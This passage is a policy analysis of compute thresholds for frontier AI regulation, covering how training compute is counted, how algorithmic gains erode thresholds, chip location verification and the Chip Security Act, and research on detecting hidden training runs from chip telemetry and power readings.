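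*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for counting nearly everything a developer spends on a project, because developers could hide compute in any exempt activity. The European Commission similarly says providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it lists several exceptions. California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts the original training run plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but it doesn't specify how to treat most other cases.

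| Work | European Commission | California SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not specified | Counts |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Does not count | Not specified | Counts, unless the teacher was already open and free |
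| Discarded runs | Failed experiments and exploratory research do not count | Not specified | Count |
| Models merged into the new one | Count | Not specified | Count, unless they were already open and free |

When one company does both the original training and the fine-tuning, the Commission treats everything after the start of pre-training as the life of a single model. When another company does the fine-tuning, it takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the second company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, or less than 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP here, so very few companies would reach the limit. This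 spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it also exempts any small modification that makes a capable model more dangerous. Casper and colleagues point out that modest further training can change such a model substantially.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed figure instead. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. A fixed figure is easier to apply because nobody needs to know how the original developer trained its model, but it is proportionally stricter for people who modify large models, because the same change takes more compute on a larger model.

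Synthetic data, meaning data that a model generates, can take more compute to generate than to train on. Suppose the example model generates 10^13 tokens and its developer trains it on the best tenth. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the selected tenth takes another 1.2 × 10^24. A developer that applied 6ND only to the tokens it trained on would report less than a quarter of the total. The Commission's rule on discarded samples prevents this, but it exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer might publish its data to lower its reported total. For a similar loophole, Casper and colleagues suggest counting the compute behind any resource that the developer itself openly released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

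How distillation is counted makes the largest difference. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". If the example model is the teacher and writes 10^12 tokens, generating them takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 2 × 10^10 parameters on 10^13 tokens, including those, takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The Commission's rules count both, so the student's total is 1.6 × 10^24, far below the EU threshold. If the teacher's own training also counts, the total is 2.56 × 10^25, sixteen times as much. Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model as a real example. Its reported development cost of under $6 million left out the cost of R1, the teacher whose outputs had improved it.

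A reasonable argument for the Commission's choice is that if the teacher is on the market, its provider has already notified the Commission about it, and counting its compute again for every student would bring many small models under rules meant for the most advanced ones. New York's legislature tried a compromise. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

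Discarded runs are harder to classify than the table suggests. Suppose a company trains four versions of a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP each and releases the best. Casper and colleagues would count all four, for a total of 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company might tell the Commission that the other three runs only taught its staff lessons, and that the guidelines exempt compute used that way. The Commission could reply that the runs should count for the same reason discarded synthetic data counts, which is that the developer needed the rejected samples to find the good ones. The guidelines don't settle the matter, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

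Merging has the opposite effect. If a developer averages the weights of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the Commission counts 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the merged model, which puts it over the threshold even though neither original model was.

Every exemption also makes the claim harder to check. Hardware records don't separate tests and failed experiments from the real training, so their total is only an upper limit on the legal count. To work out the legal count itself, someone has to judge what each job was for. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done purely to reduce risks to society, so that safety work doesn't push a developer over a threshold, and they would require an itemised report that an auditor could examine. That is practical for a regulator with access to a company's records. Two rival states would probably do better with a cruder rule that counts everything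 a cluster does, even though it would include some harmless work.

### What happens when algorithms improve

Even if both sides agree on the count and it is correct, the threshold works only if compute continues to indicate what a model can do. Better algorithms weaken that link by steadily reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26 / r^t FLOP after t years.

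Estimates of r vary widely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year from more recent work. The table applies several of these rates to a capability that first needed 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
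|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 30 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a threshold of 10^26 operations stops catching that capability almost at once, but a threshold of 10^25 still catches it two years later. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, both thresholds fail within two years. After two years at the 3x rate, an operator with a hundred H100s would still need almost nine years to reproduce the capability. After two years at a 60x rate, the same operator would need about eight days, and hardly any scheme based on counting large clusters would detect the run.

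The highest figure deserves some caution because such estimates depend on which measure of performance the researcher holds constant, and there is no agreed choice. A rate measured on one set of tasks may not apply to the capability a government fears, and it may not last. But even a factor of 3 a year is fast compared with legislation, so a law or treaty that sets a threshold needs a quick way to change it.

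*The Closing Window* describes two problems that follow. Governments can respond to the first, on monitored clusters, by lowering the threshold. The second is that a dangerous run may come to fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and a lower threshold doesn't help if nobody can enforce it.

Restrictions on compute might slow this process down, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that developers have to run experiments to develop and validate their ideas, and that some innovations require training large models. But the Commission's counting rules exempt exploratory research that leads to more efficient training, so the total leaves out most of the computing that makes the threshold less effective.

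### More capability from a smaller run

Developers now get more of a model's capability from work other than pre-training. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was more capable, but Epoch AI concluded that it probably used less training compute. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI putting more work into the later stages of training, on a smaller model. If so, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable GPT-5.

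Much of that later work is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts can take most of the compute, as with the synthetic data above, so an estimate based only on pre-training tokens becomes less accurate as reinforcement learning grows. A counting rule can correct this by including reinforcement learning compute, as SB 53 does.

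Rules for counting training compute can't account for improvements made at inference. A user or developer can get better results from a finished model, without more training, by having it reason at length or by generating many answers and keeping the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how such methods can change a model's risks while its training total stays the same. Developers can also plan to train a smaller model and use more compute each time it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches a duty to inference.

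A lower threshold can allow for some of the improvements made to a model after pre-training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that these improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, and suggests a safety buffer. If the worrying capability would take 10^26 FLOP from pre-training alone, the threshold would have to be roughly between 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP to catch a smaller model that reaches it with later improvements. A threshold that low would also catch many ordinary models.

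### Should the threshold go up or down?

In the EU, most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the industry expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, and the Commission had still not committed to an update. *Beyond Training*, from September, still describes 10^25 as the EU threshold.

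Some people want to raise the compute threshold because models have improved, while *The Closing Window* would lower it for the same reason. The proposals serve different policy goals. The AI Act's special category is for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission says this is not a fixed level of capability. As the best developers use more compute, a threshold meant to single them out has to rise. But a government worried about a particular danger, such as a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, wants to catch every model with that capability. The hundredth such model is roughly as dangerous as the first but takes less compute to train, so the threshold has to fall.

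A single compute threshold can't both follow the frontier and catch models that pose a fixed danger for long. Some researchers have proposed measuring "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. That would help with the fixed danger, but there is no agreed way to calculate it, and a developer and a regulator would have to agree on the efficiency of the developer's secret methods as well as on its FLOP. Two thresholds with different duties would be simpler. The higher one could follow the frontier, and the lower one could bring only light duties, such as a single test for the fixed danger.

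Even a low threshold misses some specialised models. When researchers set MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. Models in fields like this may need so little compute that no practical threshold would cover them. Governments need other ways to check who develops these models and how they are used.

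### A first filter, or the rule itself

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds as a filter that triggers closer examination. Developers can estimate compute before training, so they know which duties will apply. The same measure applies to every model, outsiders have some chance of verifying it, and very large runs are so expensive that the rules mostly affect companies that can afford to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden on the industry is small because only a few companies can do frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. It says 10^26 has become the standard figure for extra scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and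 what can be measured.

The defence of a compute threshold as a filter is strongest where officials can correct its mistakes. In the EU, a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can use benchmark results and other evidence to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute but has equivalent capabilities. A provider whose model is wrongly included therefore has some extra paperwork. Missing a model is more serious, because the Commission can correct that mistake only if it finds out what the model can do.

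A treaty that bans runs above a threshold has no second stage of this kind. The threshold alone determines whether a run is allowed, and if it is set too high or too low, it stays in force until the parties renegotiate. It is also unclear what the threshold should be. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only four specify thresholds. Those four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Three of them would also license or monitor smaller runs, above limits ranging from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP.

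Two of the proposals would also ban computing above a certain speed, one at 10^19 operations a second and the other at 10^20. At 10^19, a run would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and more than three years to reach 10^27. A speed limit gives inspectors time to notice a run before it finishes, and it avoids most of the counting questions because inspectors don't have to work out which computation belongs to which model. But it would also restrict companies that need fast clusters to serve customers.

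### Capability, revenue and research spending

Compute and capability work better as regulatory criteria when used in sequence, with a FLOP threshold to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide what happens next. Compute is only a proxy for capability. Tests correspond more closely to risk, and developers can repeat them after fine-tuning. But most tests come too late for early warning because the model has to exist first, and they are weak evidence of safety. A good result on a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, while a poor result may mean that the tester used the wrong prompt or that the developer trained the model to do badly on a known test. Competent testers can also reach different conclusions, and a small difference might decide whether the law applies.

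Cost is another possible trigger, and its effect depends on how the law combines it with compute. SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million, so a developer could have avoided the law by staying under either limit. As compute became cheaper, runs above 10^26 would have dropped out of the law without any change in what the models could do. Casper and colleagues recommend two independent triggers, so that a developer has to stay under both limits to avoid regulation. They point out that a company can reduce its compute use by paying people to write data, which is expensive but uses no compute, instead of generating it cheaply with a model, which uses a lot.

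Other triggers depend on the developer instead of the model. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A revenue threshold is easy to audit and protects small companies, but revenue is a weak indicator of danger, since a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train the world's most capable model.

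A threshold on research spending would catch that laboratory. A law might apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That total would include spending on failed experiments, teacher models and systems the company never releases, and no one would have to decide which model each FLOP belonged to. A spending threshold also suits developers that produce many closely related models. Casper and colleagues think policymakers may prefer to regulate the developer or the whole family of models in that case. Officials would learn which companies to watch but not when a particular run begins, so they would still need notices or tests for that. Companies might also relabel research as ordinary product work, though auditors have some experience with that from research tax credits.

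Research spending is probably the better way for a domestic regulator to decide whom to supervise, with compute used to trigger notices about individual runs. Spending is much less useful for checking on a rival state, which can fund a laboratory through a defence budget that it will not open to foreign auditors. A military laboratory also needs no revenue. Compute is a worse measure of danger than it was a few years ago, but a large run still needs chips, and a foreign government has at least some chance of finding them.

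## Where are the chips, and could a large cluster be hidden?

A government that wants to know about chips abroad may need to verify any of three claims. A location claim says where particular chips are, for example that 5,000 chips sold to a Malaysian company are in the data hall the company named. A completeness claim is that a company or state has declared every cluster it has. The third claim, that no large cluster exists outside the declared list, is weaker than completeness because it is still true if the owner forgot to declare a few hundred chips in a university basement.

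Export controls depend mainly on location. The United States wants to keep its most advanced chips out of China, so even one server smuggled there breaks the rules. A limit on training depends on the total amount of computing power used, so a dozen undeclared servers couldn't break it, but 30,000 undeclared chips could, in any country.

Selling chips under licence doesn't produce evidence for any of these claims. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that American export controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, notice when it moves on through a third country, and stop a banned buyer from renting similar chips online. The controls don't give officials any of these abilities.

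### How a location check works

GPS seems the obvious way to locate a chip, but its signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends timing a signal instead:

1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number.
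2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied.
3. The landmark measures the round trip and halves it to get the one-way time, T, in milliseconds.
4. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most D = 200 × T km away.

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, T is 2 and the chip is within 400 km. It can't be in China, which is well over 1,000 km away. But Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km away, so the chip could be in Malaysia. Replies to several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap.

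An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further from the landmark. The chip would look nearer than it is only if the signal travelled faster than the verifier thinks possible. Radio signals can travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier uses that speed instead of the slower fibre speed. This makes the test harder for honest owners to pass. For example, Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao, in China. To prove that a chip in Seoul isn't in Qingdao, a landmark in Seoul must receive a reply within 6 milliseconds if the verifier uses the fibre speed, but within 4 if it uses the speed of radio.

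Many chips in their declared locations would miss the stricter limit because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In one example from IAPS, data sent from Moscow to New York went through Stockholm and Munich, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. After some trials with real network delays, IAPS suggests that a chip in its declared location might fail to prove it in more than half of cases. A failed check is therefore a reason to ask questions, but treating it as proof of smuggling would cause many false alarms.

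Estimates of the best achievable location precision range from under 10 km to about 20 miles (32 km). The first figure is from research cited by IAPS, and the second is from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites through another outlet. Either is usually precise enough to identify a country, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

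The method is cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia would only need to update the chips' built-in software. IAPS estimates that a basic system would cost under $1 million for several years.

The main weakness of a location check is the private key. If someone extracts the key from a chip, another device can answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this the main security problem with such checks. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which would remove the need for a stored key. They correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests. For now, a location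 check is good evidence when the chips' holder is a trading company that fears prosecution, but much weaker evidence when the holder is a state with its own chip laboratories.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, the claim that the chips are in Malaysia is true, but the export control has still failed in its purpose. The licensing rules that the United States announced just before the Shenzhen meeting are meant to close this gap. They also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). To enforce the rules, officials need cloud companies' customer records.

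### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Accounts differ on what that version requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional press release that describes the bill as requiring location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking and accepts existing security practices as a mechanism.

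Both accounts could be fair, because the text is flexible. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the version congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill calls for either location tracking or inventory monitoring on exported chips. These options differ greatly in what officials can verify. If the Commerce Department accepts an inventory kept by the owner, it will only receive another declaration, whereas officials can check a timed and signed reply from a chip for themselves.

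The Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. The Senate had already put it in its own defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval it needed, agreed to keep it in the final package. Both chambers still had to pass that package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

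Much of the argument has been about whether tracking could lead to a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, claims that the Act explicitly forbids one. But the passage it quotes only rules out reading the Act as requiring a kill switch, so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

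### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but in December 2025 it launched its own location software, Fleet Intelligence. The software became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it.

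The owner installs a small open-source program on its servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program reads data about the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool also uses signal delays. Owners can show the results to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The tool works on Hopper chips such as the H100, but can check signed identities only on the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

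Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's worldwide count. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the new requirement starts, which chips it applies to, or what happens if a company refuses.

A smuggler is unlikely to install the tool, so it will mostly confirm where chips are when their owners are willing to be checked. It can still help catch chips diverted after a sale. If 2,000 chips in Singapore stop reporting in the same week, officials have a reason to send someone to look. Nvidia also says it will continue its own visits to customers' sites.

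### China's objection

China treats the same technology as a threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. According to Vietnam Star, Chinese officials have warned the company against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Nvidia replied in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

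The objection is partly commercial and political, since China opposes the export controls that tracking would enforce. But the technical worry is reasonable, because a buyer can't rule out a hidden function. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. IAPS answers that a timing check gives only an approximate location and lets owners prove their own claims. That is true of the check IAPS describes, but a buyer still has to trust that the chip does nothing else.

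A treaty would create the same problem in reverse. If the United States had to prove to China where its chips were, China would receive replies signed with keys that an American company had put in the chips, so it would probably want its own inspectors as well. Scher and Thiergart describe a version that needs very little new technology, in which inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately, but it requires a state to let a rival's inspectors into buildings that may also be used for military work.

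### How big is the cluster?

Inspectors and timing checks deal with chips that somebody has already found or declared. The chance of finding an undeclared cluster depends first on its size.

In the earlier example, 30,000 H100s took about 96 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. At the same speed of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a developer needs about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the cluster draws about 45 megawatts. (Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 1 kilowatt per H100 would give 32 megawatts.) A run of 10^25 FLOP in the same time needs about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts.

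The cluster in the example is small by the industry's current standards. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, 21 times the power of the example cluster. With the same chips, a site that size could finish the run in a little over four days. A developer who spread a 10^26 run over a year would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts.

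Under the earlier rules in Executive Order 14110, the developer would have had to report the run, but the owner of a cluster this size would not have had to report the cluster. IAPS gives the order's reporting threshold for clusters as a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. At 16-bit precision, 32,000 H100s have a maximum of about 3.2 × 10^19, roughly a third of that.

### What outsiders can see

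*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to look for undeclared data centres without the other state's permission. The table gives a rough judgement of what these methods could show for 90-day runs of different sizes.

| Run and cluster | Satellite images | Power data | Sales and customs records | Insiders and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
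| 10^27 FLOP: 320,000 chips, 450 MW | Construction and cooling are hard to miss | Demand stands out on a national grid | A gap this large should be noticeable | Many suppliers and staff know of the site |
| 10^26 FLOP: 32,000 chips, 45 MW | The building and its heat may be visible, but its purpose is uncertain | Demand stands out locally, but other industries could explain it | Useful if records in third countries are reliable | May be needed to confirm the purpose |
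| 10^25 FLOP: 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | Little distinguishes it from other buildings | Easily lost among other users | One large diverted shipment would be enough | Probably the best chance of discovery |

Commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a metre across, including cooling units, and infrared sensors can detect heat from the chips. Analysts would probably find a 450-megawatt site and then disagree about its purpose. For a 45-megawatt site, they would have many more candidates to check. If a country had 2,000 industrial sites of about that size and a method wrongly flagged 2% of them, analysts would have to investigate 40 false alarms alongside perhaps one real cluster. The true error rate therefore matters a lot, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study, as of April 2026, that measured false alarms for detecting training from power use.

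Sales records offer another way to detect undeclared chips. If a region imports far more chips than its declared data centres need, the declarations are incomplete. This works well while chips move through honest companies, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes networks that import chips legally into a third country through a shell company, relabel them and send them on to China. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that single shipments can reach 10,000 chips, about three times what the 10^25 run needs. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China in three months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, enough for the 10^26 run if one buyer had got them all. The chips probably went to many buyers, but the trade is large enough to matter for a training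 limit as well as for export control.

Records of American sales also don't include chips that China makes for itself, so an outside government would have to estimate the output of Chinese factories to count those.

Intelligence can fill some of these gaps. American authorities have hidden trackers in some server shipments, usually in the packaging, according to supply chain sources cited by I-Connect007. A tracker can reveal a smuggling route precisely, but officials first have to suspect the shipment. Insiders may know about a site that no official suspected. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines. The bill would help most with traders and employees within reach of American law. Someone working at a secret laboratory in a rival state would take a much greater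 risk by reporting it.

Wasil and colleagues point out that a determined state can hide its activities from each of these methods, and they recommend combining several. Harack and colleagues give unilateral methods a similarly limited role, making it risky to leave sites out of a declaration. That risk seems substantial for a single cluster of 45 megawatts or more, though nobody appears to have estimated it reliably.

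### Training across many sites

All of this assumes that the chips are in one place, but Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread the training of a large model over many distant data centres with very little loss of efficiency. Verification would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They chose this pessimistic assumption so that their schemes would still work if it came true, and they don't claim that developers can already do this at the frontier.

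Scher and Thiergart expect that without restrictions, the largest runs will mostly happen in a few big data centres because that is convenient, but a state that meant to cheat on a ban would have a reason to accept some inconvenience. They give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site that could take part in a distributed run. Seven such sites would have enough chips for the 10^26 run, and each would draw only 7 megawatts. If the distance between sites slowed the run by a fifth, it would need about 40,000 chips, or eight sites.

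Using more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. By the same formula as for sampling records, if inspectors have an independent 10% chance of finding each of seven sites, they have a 52% chance of finding at least one. If the chance for each site is 2%, the overall chance falls to 13%. Splitting the run therefore helps a cheater only if small sites are much harder to find than one large one, which the table suggests they are. Finding one site with 5,000 chips would reveal a false declaration, but would not yet show that a forbidden training run had taken place.

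Distributed training mainly changes which claim the verifier needs. If only large clusters can do large runs, it is enough to show that no large cluster is missing from the list. But if small clusters can work together, a forbidden run could be under way even when no large cluster is missing, so the verifier needs a list that is closer to complete. The list could still omit some small sites, but only if their combined chips were too few for the run.

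This is why Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. The supply chain has few manufacturers, and a chip can be counted as missing without anyone knowing where it is. But the count has to be very accurate. In an inventory of 20.2 million chips, the 32,000 needed for the 10^26 run are 0.16%, and the 3,200 needed for the 10^25 run are 0.016%. Chips that break, change hands or sit in warehouses could easily produce errors larger than these.

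The parties would also have to agree on which chips to count. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Including them would make the inventory much larger and harder to maintain, while leaving them out would give a cheater another source of compute. Chips already in use are also a problem because nobody tracked them from the factory. Scher and Thiergart include finding and tracking those chips in the work that has to begin before there is an agreement to verify.

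## What is a known data centre running, and was that model tested?

Suppose a company has declared a data centre with 10,000 chips, and inspectors have counted them. The inspectors still don't know what the chips are doing. The company could claim that the chips run only inference, not training. It could claim, more specifically, that they serve one model, M. Or it could claim that M passed an agreed set of tests and is running with its safeguards on.

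Amodo, an engineering company that builds verification hardware, gives similar claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* as examples of what could be verified. It asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check several claims and others only one. Checking a more precise claim requires more confidential material.

| Claim | What goes into the check | What the verifier learns | What stays secret |
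|---|---|---|---|
| The chips do inference, not training | Readings of power, current or chip activity, sometimes with recordings of permitted work | Whether the activity looks like training, or unlike the declared work | Weights, data, prompts and answers |
| The chips serve model M | A fingerprint of M's weights, and a random sample of recorded prompts and answers | Whether the sampled answers came from M | Weights, prompts and answers |
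| M passed the agreed tests with its safeguards on | M, its safeguards, the test questions and the scoring rule | A score, or only a pass or fail | The weights from the tester, and the questions from the developer |

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use a chip differently. Both pass data forward through the model, but training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, and then an update, which changes them. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. In a large run, thousands of chips also pause together about once a second to exchange results, and the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with these pauses.

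A verifier could look for these patterns in the chip's own sensors, on the cable that powers the chip, or on the supply to the whole building. Researchers tried all three in 2026.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine built-in sensor readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier, a program that sorts the recordings into training and non-training, was right 98.2% of the time. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the non-training runs as training.

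They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier to detect them, ending with 20 families of disguise. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they left each family out of its training data in turn and then tested it on that family. It still did well on most of them, but on the hardest its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

These figures apply only if the readings are genuine. A cloud company monitoring its customers can reasonably assume they are, because a customer controls only its own software. An owner of the chips also controls the software that reports the readings, and could invent them or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method would then need special hardware to protect the readings. The method therefore gives much better evidence about a cloud customer than about a rival state.

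A probe on the power cable avoids this problem, because the verifier owns the probe and the chip's software can't change what it measures. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

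They also made 680 recordings of training in four disguises. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without having seen them before. It caught the fourth, which hides small updates among ordinary inference, only 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule based on the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so a new disguise might evade detection more often.

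The four disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. At those rates, the 96-day run on 30,000 H100s from the earlier example would take 134 to 313 days, which gives inspectors more time to find it.

### Checking against the declared work

A classifier has to learn what forbidden work looks like. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested an alternative that Scher and Thiergart had proposed, which needs no examples of training. The verifier records the permitted work on the operator's own chip, and a program then flags anything that looks different.

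The experiment used 62 runs on one H200, totalling 23.4 hours of current recordings. The declared activities were idling, reading prompts and generating answers. The program flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. But these windows came from the recordings Kimpson had used for development, which makes the test easier than one on fresh data.

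In a stricter test on a separate day, the program ran as a continuous monitor. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For the other 141, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for nearly all of that time, including when the alarm occurred. It was answering prompts for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms during that period, but the period is so short that the true false-alarm rate for such work could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

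This monitor tests a slightly different claim, that the chip is doing only what its owner declared. It was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, such as ordinary matrix calculations. Those alarms would be useful under an agreement that requires every job to be declared, but they would be false alarms under one that only restricts training. Even when the chip is training, an alarm doesn't show that a new model exists, because the monitor also flagged a run that discarded every update.

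The method's main weakness is its reference recordings of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains while the verifier is recording, the monitor treats training as normal. In one test, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss the hardest hidden run completely. The monitor raised no extra false alarms, so its output would look the same to inspectors as it would at an honest company.

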